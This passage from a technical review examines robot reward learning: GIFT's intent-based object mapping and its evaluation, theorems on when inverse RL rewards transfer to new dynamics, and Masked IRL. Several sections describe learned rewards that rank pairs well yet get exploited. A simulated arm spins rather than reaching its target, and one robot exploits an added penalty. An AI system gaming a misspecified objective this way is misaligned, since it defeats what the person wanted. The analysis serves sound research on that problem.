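| Cut-off | Accepted as a paintbrush | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | toothbrush | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.65 | toothbrush, watercolours | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
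| 0.55 | toothbrush, watercolours, broomstick | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | all four | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

Moving the cut-off changes how many objects the robot accepts, but not their order. The toothbrush ranks above the clay, so any cut-off that accepts the clay also accepts the toothbrush. The best F1 here comes from accepting every object, so the oracle no longer distinguishes between them.

Averaging the similarities in appearance and wording would not help much either. According to Amin and colleagues, the toothbrush and the broomstick are close to the paintbrush in both, while the clay and a tablet with a stylus are far from it in both. If the toothbrush scores higher than the clay on both similarities, it will also score higher on any weighted average.

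Without the intent, GPT-4o had a high rate of false negatives because it failed to recognise which objects were relevant. This differs from the tidying experiments by Collin and Ayub, where a language model placed too many objects that it should have left out. GPT-4o may have rejected too many because it was prompted to choose "distractor" unless it found a strong match, and few matches look strong without an intent.

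Only the two harder tasks include the confusing objects in their F1 scores, so some of GIFT's advantage on those tasks comes from test objects chosen because their appearance and names mislead. This is a fair way to expose a weakness, but the size of the lead depends on how many such objects the test contains, and a real desk or kitchen may have fewer.

### A disagreement about the diamond ring

The paper's main text and caption give contradictory descriptions of one figure. The figure plots how similar various objects are to a diamond ring, the valuable object in training, in appearance on one axis and in wording on the other. In the main text, Amin and colleagues write that a worthless paper ring is very similar to the diamond ring, while a MacBook Pro and an iPad Pro are dissimilar. In the caption, the two computers are close to the diamond ring and the paper ring is further away.

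The plot can't resolve the question of the paper ring because it labels only the diamond ring, the MacBook Pro, the iPad Pro and an iPhone. Amin and colleagues repeat the main text's version on the project's website, and the robot test also fits it, since the appearance-based method chose the paper ring. So the caption is probably wrong. If it were right, the plot would be evidence that surface similarity works well for valuables, the opposite of what Amin and colleagues use it to show.

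### What a pairwise win rate measures

A win rate measures how often a reward puts two trajectories in the right order. Suppose a robot has 100 candidate trajectories, and its learned reward ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst one first. The misplaced trajectory appears in 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and those are the only errors, so the win rate is 98%. But a robot that carries out its top-ranked trajectory will choose the worst one. With n candidates, this mistake affects only 2/n of the pairs, so it gets harder to notice in the win rate as n grows.

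A learned reward can also have a low win rate and still lead the robot to the best behaviour. If it ranks the best of 100 trajectories first and orders the other 99 at random, its expected win rate is only 51%, but the robot always chooses the best one. Win rate gives every pair the same weight, whether the two trajectories are almost equally good or one of them pours coffee on a laptop. Regret measures what matters to the person, which is the true reward lost when the robot chooses the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest.

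This is why the learned reward in Tien and colleagues' feeding task could rank nearly every pair of trajectories correctly while the robot that optimised it often failed. GIFT's experiments used a linear reward over named features, which allows fewer strange optima than a neural network does. Still, the test trajectories came from a generator, and a planner searching for the highest score may find others that the generator never produced.

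*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models for robots, makes a similar distinction. It places GIFT among methods whose scores are meaningful only for ranking items like those in training. That is enough to choose among a few candidates or filter recorded runs. Training a policy requires a much more reliable score, because optimization will push the policy toward situations where the score is wrong.

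In tests by Liang and colleagues, a model called RoboReward was good at ranking finished runs. The tenth that it rated highest contained about twice the usual share of fully completed runs. But the version with four billion parameters registered only 4.4% of the moments at which a robot lost progress. Liang and colleagues did not test GIFT. The win rates support using GIFT to choose between whole trajectories, but they provide little evidence about how a policy trained on its score would behave.

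### The test on the Franka arm

Amin and colleagues recreated the packing and drawer tasks for the real arm, using physical objects held out of training. The intents came from demonstrations on the Franka itself, which matters because real demonstrations can be clumsy in ways that simulated ones are not.

Each method then scored a set of four trajectories that the arm could physically carry out, one for each object. The maximum entropy formula turned the four scores into probabilities, and Amin and colleagues repeated this with newly sampled sets of trajectories. On the project's website, Amin and colleagues list the object that each method chose:

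| Method | Pack art supplies | Store valuables |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | modelling clay | iPhone |
| Appearance (DINO) | dish scrubber | paper ring |
| Wording (BERT) | toothbrush | digital clock |
| GPT-4o without the intent | salt shaker | hand sanitiser |

The paper's chart shows a pepper grinder where the website shows a salt shaker, presumably the same object. Without the intent, GPT-4o makes choices that look odd, possibly because it labels all four objects as distractors. The old reward would then score only the motion, and the choice would depend on details such as how far the arm has to lift.

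GIFT gave the right object the highest probability both times, though perhaps not by much. Equal scores would give each of the four objects a probability of 0.25, and the chart's probability axis has marks only up to 0.4. If the clay had a probability of 0.4 and the other three objects 0.2 each, the clay's score would be higher than theirs by ln 2, or about 0.69 points. A robot that always picks the highest-scoring object would then pack the clay every time, but one that samples from these probabilities would pack something else in 60% of runs.

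This experiment tests whether the mapped reward scores the motion with the right object highest out of four prepared motions. It doesn't measure how often the arm finds the clay, grasps it and gets it into the bag. Measuring that success rate would require many complete runs in which the robot perceives the scene, plans its own motion and recovers from slips, and Amin and colleagues report no such runs. Each candidate motion handles a different object, so the test also doesn't show whether GIFT ranks a good route above a bad one for the same object. That comparison matters most for a task like Place Mug, where the person cares about the path.

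### What the comparisons leave open

The comparison with GPT-4o alone comes closest to testing GIFT's main idea, but it changes two things at once. GIFT's mapping step uses motivations that the model inferred from the demonstrations. GPT-4o alone has neither those motivations nor any information about which training objects the person packed, because it receives only two lists of names. If the first list contains a paintbrush and a snack, common sense isn't enough to determine whether the new clay or the new crackers belong in the bag.

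The result shows, unsurprisingly, that information from the demonstrations helps, but it doesn't show that the model needs to turn this information into a stated intent first. Testing that would require giving the model the demonstrations and asking for the mapping directly. Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for tidying and found that writing a summary first clearly helped. A stated intent may well help GIFT in the same way, but Amin and colleagues didn't test this. Their prompt may also put the rival method at a disadvantage, since it tells the model to ignore any mention of motivations and then mentions them several times.

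The other baselines, DINO and BERT, are old. They were reasonable choices for showing that surface similarity can mislead, but they poorly represent the best similarity measure available in 2026. When Wu and colleagues matched objects by name, switching networks changed the accuracy by about six percentage points, so the choice of network matters.

Similarity can also improve when a model learns it from a person's own choices. Collin and Ayub's small personalised model matched a method based on a large language model on real people's arrangements. It took 0.1 seconds per scene on an ordinary processor, compared with 8.4 seconds for the language model. It can't handle unfamiliar objects, but its accuracy suggests that the leads over DINO and BERT are partly due to those models' fixed, general-purpose measures of similarity, and would be smaller against a measure trained for the task.

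GIFT also receives the correct text name for every object, so its results assume perfect recognition. Camera-based recognition errors, such as labeling the clay as a sponge, would lower its performance by an unknown amount.

GIFT was not tested in a user study. The simulated person has one clear intent per task and never makes exceptions, and nobody outside the project judged whether the robot's choices were what they wanted. TidyBot's tidying method did much worse on real people's arrangements than in written scenarios with clear rules, though the real arrangements were scored by a stricter measure. GIFT's win rates could also fall with people whose idea of an art supply or a valuable differs from the researchers'.

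Even the claim that similarity should change with the intent has limited direct support. The charts of win rates and F1 scores have one panel per task and don't separate the two intents for the backpack or the drawer. The direct evidence for it is the pair of example scenes with the notebook and the headset.

### Later work and newer models

The closest later test is in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the same laboratory. The paper presents FLEX, which adopts GIFT's idea of using a language model to infer the intent behind what a person does. In FLEX, the model infers the intent from a typed correction and uses it to widen a feature, for example from "distance to the laptop" to "distance to electronics".

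In a simulated grid world where widening a feature was the only edit needed, FLEX scored 0.91 and a method that could only add features scored 0.59, on a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best). Twelve people who used the system also rated it above two other methods for understanding their intent, although the researchers told them which preference to teach. This supports the general idea that a stated intent helps a robot generalise. The study doesn't replicate GIFT, which it didn't test, and it again uses GPT-4o as the language model.

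The survey by Liang and colleagues includes much newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but uses them to judge videos of robots at work. These general-purpose models noticed a dropped object far more reliably than an object placed in the wrong location. GIFT avoids this difficulty by working from names, so the finding is more relevant to a future version that uses camera images than to the published one.

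Neither of these works reruns GIFT's experiments, and anyone who wants to will have to rebuild much of the setup. The paper's appendix contains the prompts, but Amin and colleagues describe their public repository as the source code of the project's website.

In a rerun with current models, better image and text networks could narrow the lead over DINO and BERT. The lead over the language model without an intent should last longer, because even a much stronger model can't work out from two lists of names what the person chose to pack.

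## What can be proved about a learned reward in a new environment?

GIFT's experiments cover a few dozen objects, and a household robot would encounter far more. A theorem can cover every environment of a certain kind if its assumptions hold. Most theorems about transfer concern a change in the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows each action. A heavier arm, a slippery table or a new wall in a maze changes the dynamics. Replacing a paintbrush with clay is a different kind of change, for which these theorems are much less useful.

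### Two rewards that agree until the arm changes

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour as it was. One can take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add this amount to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The added amounts cancel in pairs over a whole run, leaving only −Φ of the first state. The total reward of every run from the same starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the runs keep the same order. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant, no other change is safe in every environment.

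Suppose a paintbrush can be on the table, in the bag or on the floor. It starts on the table, and the arm has two commands, left and right. In training, "left" drops the brush in the bag and "right" drops it on the floor, where it stays. The person's true reward is 1 for every step the brush spends in the bag. With γ = 0.9, "left" earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 and "right" earns 0.

Now take a potential of 9 for the table, 10 for the bag and 0 for the floor, and work out the new reward for each command:

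- On the table, "left" gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0.
- On the table, "right" gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9.
- In the bag, either command gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and on the floor either gives 0.

The new reward amounts to "never press right when the brush is on the table", with no reference to the bag. Then someone mounts the arm the other way round, which swaps the effects of the two commands.

| Arm | Command | Where the brush goes | True reward, total | Learned reward, total |
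|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | left | bag | 9 | 0 |
| Training | right | floor | 0 | −9 |
| Reversed | left | floor | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | right | bag | 9 | −9 |

On the training arm, "left" scores 9 points higher than "right" under both rewards, so even a careless demonstrator would make the same mistakes equally often under either. On the reversed arm, a robot following the learned reward sends the brush to the floor.

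This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' result, because their added amount depends on the state that follows, so it would correctly favour "right" on the reversed arm. The problem arises when a reward depends only on the state and the command and has the training arm's behaviour built into its numbers. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such rewards as entangled with the dynamics and found that they often just encourage copying the expert.

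### Why more demonstrations don't settle it

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much stays open. They assume the noisily optimal person of maximum entropy IRL, and suppose that the robot already knows how often this person takes each action a in each state s, written π(a|s). Let v(s) be the total reward the person can expect from state s onwards. Then for any choice of v, sensible or not, exactly one reward explains the behaviour:

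r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected value of v in the next state)

The constant λ sets how noisy the person's choices are. With three states and two commands, the reward consists of six numbers. The behaviour provides only three numbers, the probability of "left" in each state, because the probability of "right" follows from it. This leaves three numbers undetermined, one per state, which is why v stays free. The potential in the example was one way of choosing them. Extra demonstrations on the same arm only measure the same three probabilities more precisely.

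*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, which a real arm has. It also identifies a second freedom in the reward, which can change in any way on states and actions that the demonstrator never reaches.

One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state. In the example, the training arm then shows that the bag is worth one point per step more than the floor, which is enough to choose correctly on the reversed arm. Fu and colleagues proved that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the training environment meets a technical condition. They also proved the converse, that only a state-only reward can transfer to all dynamics. But a state-only reward can't express a preference about the action itself, such as a dislike of jerky commands.

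### Learning from more than one environment

The other remedy is to watch the same person in different environments. A person using the reversed arm presses "right", which rules out "never press right". Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with the same states and actions determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether they do that a computer can run. The test stacks the two sets of transition probabilities into a matrix and checks whether its rank, the number of independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

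In the brush example, the rank would have to be 5, but the two arms give a rank of only 4. Both arms take the brush off the table at the first command, so no demonstration shows how much the person would value leaving it there. Whether this matters depends on the new arm. A third arm that drops the brush in the wrong place one time in five still has to move it, so any reward that fits the first two arms gives the right behaviour on the third. The missing value does matter for an arm that can hold still, because that arm could leave the brush on the table. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether a particular new environment depends on any part of the reward that the old ones left undetermined.

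Rolland and colleagues proved that a robot cannot fully identify a reward that depends on something that changes by itself, like the weather, however many experts it observes in different environments. A person might enjoy sunny days more, but this never affects what they do. They also showed that the robot can sometimes act correctly without the full reward. In a simulated grid with random wind, they used four experts in different winds to recover a reward that was wrong but still produced the right policy under a new distribution of winds.

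Knowing which few features the reward depends on also helps to identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, Rolland and colleagues showed that the reward was not identifiable in general, but could be recovered exactly when it was restricted to a weighted sum of three known features.

### When the two environments are nearly the same

These results assume exact knowledge of the person's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that they can be badly misleading when the robot has only a finite set of demonstrations. Their example has two states, one of which the person prefers. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state slightly shifts the odds of what happens next. This pair of environments passes the rank test however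 slight the shift. But because the person had almost no influence on what happened, both sets of demonstrations would look almost optimal even under the exact reverse of the true reward, and a learner could recover that reward instead. In a third environment, where the robot can choose whether to stay in the better state, the reversed reward makes it leave more often than it stays.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The rewards that one environment can't tell apart form a flat space, and θ measures how differently the spaces of the two environments are tilted. If the demonstrations are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward in both environments, the loss in any third environment is at most

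ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this guarantee about 91 times weaker. The constant is also discouraging, since under the usual entropy model the guarantee weakens exponentially as the person looks further ahead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the demonstrations must fit extremely well before the bound is of any use, though it describes the worst case. In their simulations, with between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each of two experts, transfer improved as the environments became more different.

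They also proved that a reward learned in only one environment transfers approximately to dynamics close to the original, with a loss that grows with the angle between the two. This result probably covers a slightly worn gripper, but it doesn't cover a reversed arm.

### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, the robot should choose them carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can pick from a fixed set of dynamics and request a demonstration in each one it picks. This suits a laboratory where it is easy to change the friction or move an object but an expert's time is scarce.

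They assume a finite number of states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a demonstrator whose noise level the learner knows. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. After that, it always picks the environment where it can learn the most about them, which it measures by how strongly the best behaviour there would change if the weights changed in directions that are still uncertain.

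After N demonstrations in total, the worst loss over the whole set of environments is, with high probability, at most roughly

d* · d / N

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of independent directions of the weights that the set can reveal, and d* is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Twice as many demonstrations give about half the loss. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase, so adding redundant environments to the set does little harm.

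For an environment outside the set, the guarantee has a second term that doesn't depend on N. More data shrinks the error in the weights along directions that training could reveal, but the error along directions that no available environment reveals can be as large as the limit on the weights allows. If the best behaviour in the new environment depends on those directions, the loss may stay high however many demonstrations are added, and only a different set of training environments can reduce it.

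Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 simulated demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. In one kind of training set, all ten dynamics differed about equally from each other. In the other, some were nearly redundant and others very different.

| Method | Evenly different dynamics | Unevenly different dynamics |
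|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier active method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying actions in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Choosing environments carefully gains almost nothing over taking each in turn when their dynamics differ evenly, but it helps when some environments are redundant. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy. This suggests that IRL's usual advantage over copying depends on seeing varied environments, at least when the reward has a separate number for every state and action, as it did here.

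In a second test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The active method often picked unsolvable mazes. When every goal is walled off, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the remaining squares are all worth the same.

The theorem covers only the version with a first phase, and that version did slightly worse than the one without it. The right length for this phase depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues can't compute it and instead set it to a third of the budget. All the demonstrators were simulated and followed the assumed noise model exactly.

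### Choosing what kind of feedback to give

A person can also compare two runs, correct one, or press an emergency stop. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, put all of these into one form. If the person prefers run A to run B and never makes mistakes, then the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

where Φ now stands for a run's list of feature totals. Each such inequality cuts away some of the possible weights. A demonstration supplies many at once, because it beats every alternative from the same start. With a budget of five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations left the fewest possibilities. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave strictly fewer than any other kind, apart from degenerate cases, because they can also rank two bad runs, or runs from different starting points.

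Even unlimited feedback can fail if it all comes from one environment. Larian and colleagues prove that this happens when a second environment can produce a difference in features that is not a linear combination of the differences the first can produce. Some wrong weights then satisfy all possible feedback from the first environment but violate feedback from the second. The proof constructs such weights by taking a direction u at right angles to every difference in the first environment and adding a large enough multiple of it to the true weights. This addition doesn't change how the weights score those differences, so the wrong weights still satisfy all feedback from the first environment.

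The art bag is a small example of this. In the training scene, packing the brush changes the two features, "paintbrush in the bag" and "art supply in the bag", from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to that change. Adding 2.08 × (1, −1) to the weights for "pack art supplies", (0, 2.08), gives (2.08, 0), the weights for "pack the paintbrush". Adding 3 × (1, −1) instead gives (3, −0.92), which fits the training scene equally well but makes the robot avoid clay.

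Larian and colleagues choose the lessons with a greedy algorithm, HSCOT. It first picks the environments that together make all the useful inequalities available, then the feedback that covers them. They tested it on grids with varying layouts, keeping 10 of the 50 for evaluation. In one family of grids, HSCOT left zero regret on the unseen layouts with every kind of feedback, and in another, which contained lava, it left almost none. Random feedback with the same budget did worse throughout. HSCOT also used fewer environments, for example 5.5 on average instead of 7.1 when teaching by demonstration in the lava grids.

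The comparison makes HSCOT look somewhat better than it should, because random feedback is a weak baseline. The algorithm also needs a teacher who knows the true weights and can calculate which inequalities each lesson would add. A person packing for an art class has no explicit weights to work from. The results therefore show how few lessons could be enough with an ideal teacher. Villin and colleagues' setting, where the learner chooses without knowing the reward, is closer to what a robot could do.

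### GIFT's error bound

GIFT changes the description of the scene instead, and one worry is that this could distort the score by any amount. Amin and colleagues answer it with a short proof in their appendix. They assume that, for some constant L, any two states satisfy

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ L · (1 − K(s, s′ | ω̂))

This is a smoothness assumption, known as a Lipschitz condition. States that are similar for the inferred intent ω̂ must get similar scores from the learned reward R. GIFT's score for a run is the sum of R(f(s′)) over its states, where f is the mapping, and the score without the mapping is the sum of R(s′). The gap between two sums is at most the sum of the gaps, so

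|R̃(ξ′ | ω̂) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L · Σ (1 − K(f(s′), s′ | ω̂))

with the sum taken over all the states in the run. For a run of three states with similarities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and with L = 2, the right-hand side is 2 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.8. The mapping can't have moved the score by more than 0.8.

In the earlier example with R = 2φ₁ − φ₂, packing the clay scored −0.4 without a mapping and 3.8 when the clay counted as a paintbrush, a gap of 4.2. GIFT's implementation gives every match a similarity of 1, so the right-hand side is zero for any L, and the assumption is therefore false here. When K is 1, the assumption requires the old reward to give clay and paintbrush identical scores before any mapping, and a reward that did so wouldn't need GIFT.

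Amin and colleagues offer the bound only as intuition for their implementation. They suggest that a continuous similarity, such as a language model's confidence, could satisfy the assumption. It could, but L may have to be very large. At the three moments of the clay run, the mapping changes the score by 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0. If K is 0.6 throughout, L must be at least 2.0 / 0.4 = 5, and the bound is 5 × 1.2 = 6. If the model is far more confident and K is 0.99, L must be at least 2.0 / 0.01 = 200, and the bound is 200 × 0.03 = 6 again. Greater confidence in the match doesn't tighten the bound, because L has to rise to compensate. A bound of 6 is also too loose to help choose between the clay and the watercolours, whose scores were 0.2 apart.

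The proof requires a single similarity score for each whole state, but GIFT scores each object separately. In a scene with matched clay and an unmatched distractor, such as a toothbrush, the clay scores 1 and the toothbrush scores 0. Amin and colleagues don't specify how to combine these scores.

### Distance from the wrong target

If the assumption does hold, the bound limits how far GIFT's score can be from R(ξ′), the learned reward's own score for the unmapped scene. But Amin and colleagues introduce GIFT because that score may be arbitrary when a scene contains unfamiliar objects. A small bound means that the mapping barely changed an unreliable score. In the clay example, the method's whole benefit is raising the score from −0.4 to 3.8, yet this change counts as error in the inequality.

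The person cares about the distance to their own reward, R*. That distance splits into two parts:

|R(f(ξ′)) − R*(ξ′)| ≤ |R(f(ξ′)) − R*(f(ξ′))| + |R*(f(ξ′)) − R*(ξ′)|

The first part is the learned reward's error on a scene made of familiar objects, which better demonstrations can reduce. The second is how much the person minds the difference between clay and a paintbrush. A smoothness assumption about R* could limit this second part, but nobody can check that assumption by inspecting the robot. If the two parts together were at most B for every run, the run the robot chose would be at most 2B worse for the person than the best run, since the robot could overrate its choice and underrate the best run by up to B each. Amin and colleagues' proof does not provide such a B.

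The formula also takes the inferred intent as given. If the person means "set aside painting supplies" but the language model infers "pack art supplies", GIFT scores packing the clay at 3.8, while the mapping for the correct intent gave it 2.0. The error is 1.8, but the similarity under the inferred intent is 1, so the formula gives zero. Amin and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that the language model may vary unpredictably in how abstract an intent it infers.

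### New dynamics and new objects

The theorems about several environments cover changes in what the robot's actions do. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues require every environment to have the same states and actions, so their theorems don't cover new kinds of objects. Larian and colleagues allow different layouts, as long as the same features describe every layout and mean the same thing in each.

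That framework could cover clay if the robot's feature list already included "art supply in the bag" and the robot computed that feature correctly for clay. Clay would then be a new combination of known features. If the list lacks that feature, or a camera network computes it wrongly for clay, the guarantee doesn't apply. The demonstrations contain no clay, so they are consistent with any reward for it, which is the second freedom described in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

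To fill this gap, GIFT relies on a language model's judgement that clay and a paintbrush play the same role. None of these theorems bounds how often such judgements are wrong, but testing can. If a person checked the mappings for 100 objects drawn at random from a household and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate for objects from that household is below 3%. That bound would not apply to another household, or to the same objects under another intent.

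## Can a reward be trained to depend only on what matters to the person?

GIFT reuses the old reward unchanged, including any accidental preferences that the robot picked up from the demonstrations. Several recent methods use extra information from people while the robot is still learning the reward, so that it picks up fewer accidental preferences.

### How irrelevant inputs get into a reward

Researchers call it causal confusion when a reward comes to depend on something that accompanies good behaviour without being the reason for it. Reward models for chatbots can also come to depend on the length or style of an answer, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence.

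Tien and colleagues varied the training conditions to see what worsens causal confusion. In a simulated task where a robot arm has to reach a target, the learned reward ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but a robot that optimised it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, against 82.7% with the true reward. Instead, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster joints had correlated with slightly higher true reward in the training runs, so the learned reward slightly favoured speed, and spinning produced speeds far above any in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the reward's inputs, performance improved drastically. The more of these irrelevant inputs they left in, the worse the robot did.

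Deleting inputs doesn't always help. It didn't in the feeding task, where the misleading signal came from the position of the spoon, which the reward needs. Hiding an input that matters can also make the robot fail much more often. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4%.

These problems were hard to detect from accuracy on held-out pairs. In tests with simulated labelling noise, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the situations in the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty too, and performance got even worse.

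A better method therefore has to find out which inputs matter, without losing a necessary one when it gets this wrong.

### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) takes this information from a spoken or written instruction. In its task, a Franka arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is a list of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. The user demonstrates a route and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A single network learns the reward for all instructions. This reward, r(s | ℓ), is the score of state s given instruction ℓ.

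GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers and returns a mask m, a list of ones and zeros. If mⱼ is 1, number j matters for this instruction. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros for everything else.

During training, the program takes each number that the mask marks as irrelevant, adds random noise between 0 and 1 to it, and measures how much the reward changes:

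L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

The sum covers all the states in the demonstrations and all 19 numbers. For a relevant number, 1 − mⱼ is zero, so the reward can respond to it without penalty. The network then learns by minimising

L_IRL + λ · L_mask

where L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss, which is small when the demonstrations are probable. The constant λ sets how much the mask counts. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

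### Why a penalty tolerates wrong masks

The effect is easy to calculate for a linear reward. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so adding it to an input with weight w changes the reward by 0.5 × |w| on average. The loss therefore penalizes the weight on each supposedly irrelevant input in proportion to the weight's size.

In the art bag, the features "paintbrush in the bag" and "art supply in the bag" always had the same value in training, so any split of 2.08 points between them fit the demonstrations equally well. Suppose a mask marks the paintbrush feature as irrelevant. Moving points from that feature to the other lowers the penalty without changing the fit, so the learner ends up with all 2.08 points on "art supply".

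A simpler approach, explicit masking, sets the irrelevant inputs to zero. It gives the same answer as the penalty for the art bag but handles mistakes differently. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant. Masking removes that position from the network's input, so no number of demonstrations can teach the network to keep the mug away from the laptop. With the penalty, the network still receives the position. If the laptop is in a different place in each scene and the person always goes around it, a reward that ignores the laptop makes the demonstrations improbable. Keeping some dependence on the laptop can then lower the total loss, despite the penalty.

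This tolerance depends on demonstrations that contradict the mask, and the art bag example has none. If the mask wrongly marks "art supply" as irrelevant, even a tiny λ makes the penalty move all 2.08 points onto the paintbrush, just as deletion would.

Hwang and colleagues tested Masked IRL on simulated people who like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as the distance from the laptop or the tilt of the mug. Of the 242 possible preferences, they used 40 for training and 30 others for testing, after brief fine-tuning. LC-RL, a baseline that receives the instruction but no mask, needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to reach a comparable win rate, though the paper gives this figure as an average in one place and as an upper limit in others. Explicit masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL.

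Explicit masking also beat LC-RL when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, explicit masking did poorly, especially when there were many demonstrations, while the penalty kept its advantage.

### Working out what "stay away" refers to

People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, much as in GIFT's first step. If the demonstration stays further from the laptop than the shortest path does, GPT-5 completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

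A route's geometry can mislead, since a route that rises high above the table and passes directly over the laptop increases the distance to both. The prompt's sample answer for this case is "Stay away from the table", on the reasoning that someone protecting a low object like a laptop would go around it rather than over it. If a demonstration avoids two objects, the model can return two instructions.

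Hwang and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some commands lacked the object ("Stay close") and others lacked the relation ("Table"). On average, 76.4% of the clarifications included the right instruction. A single random guess would be right one time in three when the object is missing and one time in two when the relation is missing, or about 42% of the time on average.

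They then compared GPT-4o's masks with the correct ones. In the table, precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that really are relevant, recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask keeps, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

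Recall fell slightly after clarification, although the paper's caption describes an improvement in every measure. One likely reason is that a wrong clarification makes the mask drop the object that mattered. A vague instruction mostly leads GPT-4o to keep unnecessary inputs along with the necessary ones, which wastes demonstrations. Recall was perfect for clear instructions, but each of them concerned a single feature, so this result is less impressive than it seems. The bad masks that hurt explicit masking earlier probably came from longer instructions.

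On preferences not used in training, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague instructions. That figure is somewhat inflated because Hwang and colleagues trained on clarifications from the most accurate of five rounds.

For the test on a real Franka arm, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. With GPT-4o's masks, Masked IRL's average regret on test preferences was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% lower. As in GIFT's test on the Franka arm, the candidate trajectories came from a fixed set. In example runs on the project page, Hwang and colleagues asked the robot to stay close to the table and away from the person's face. LC-RL often failed to do both at once, while Masked IRL did both and kept the cup upright.

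### When a feature matters only sometimes

A mask treats an input as relevant or irrelevant for a whole instruction, but in a kitchen, the distance to the stove matters a great deal when a burner is on high and hardly at all when it is off. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that the person's preference stays the same in both cases. Someone who values safety over speed still does when the stove heats up, but the heat changes how much a given distance contributes to safety.

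Their method adds a step between the features and the reward. A small network takes the value of one feature φᵢ, such as the distance to the stove, together with the whole state s, and returns a calibrated feature between 0 and 1:

φ′ᵢ = φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

R(s) = θ · φ′(s)

A value of 1 means the robot fully respects the feature in its present context. The weights θ still express the person's trade-offs and don't change with the heat.

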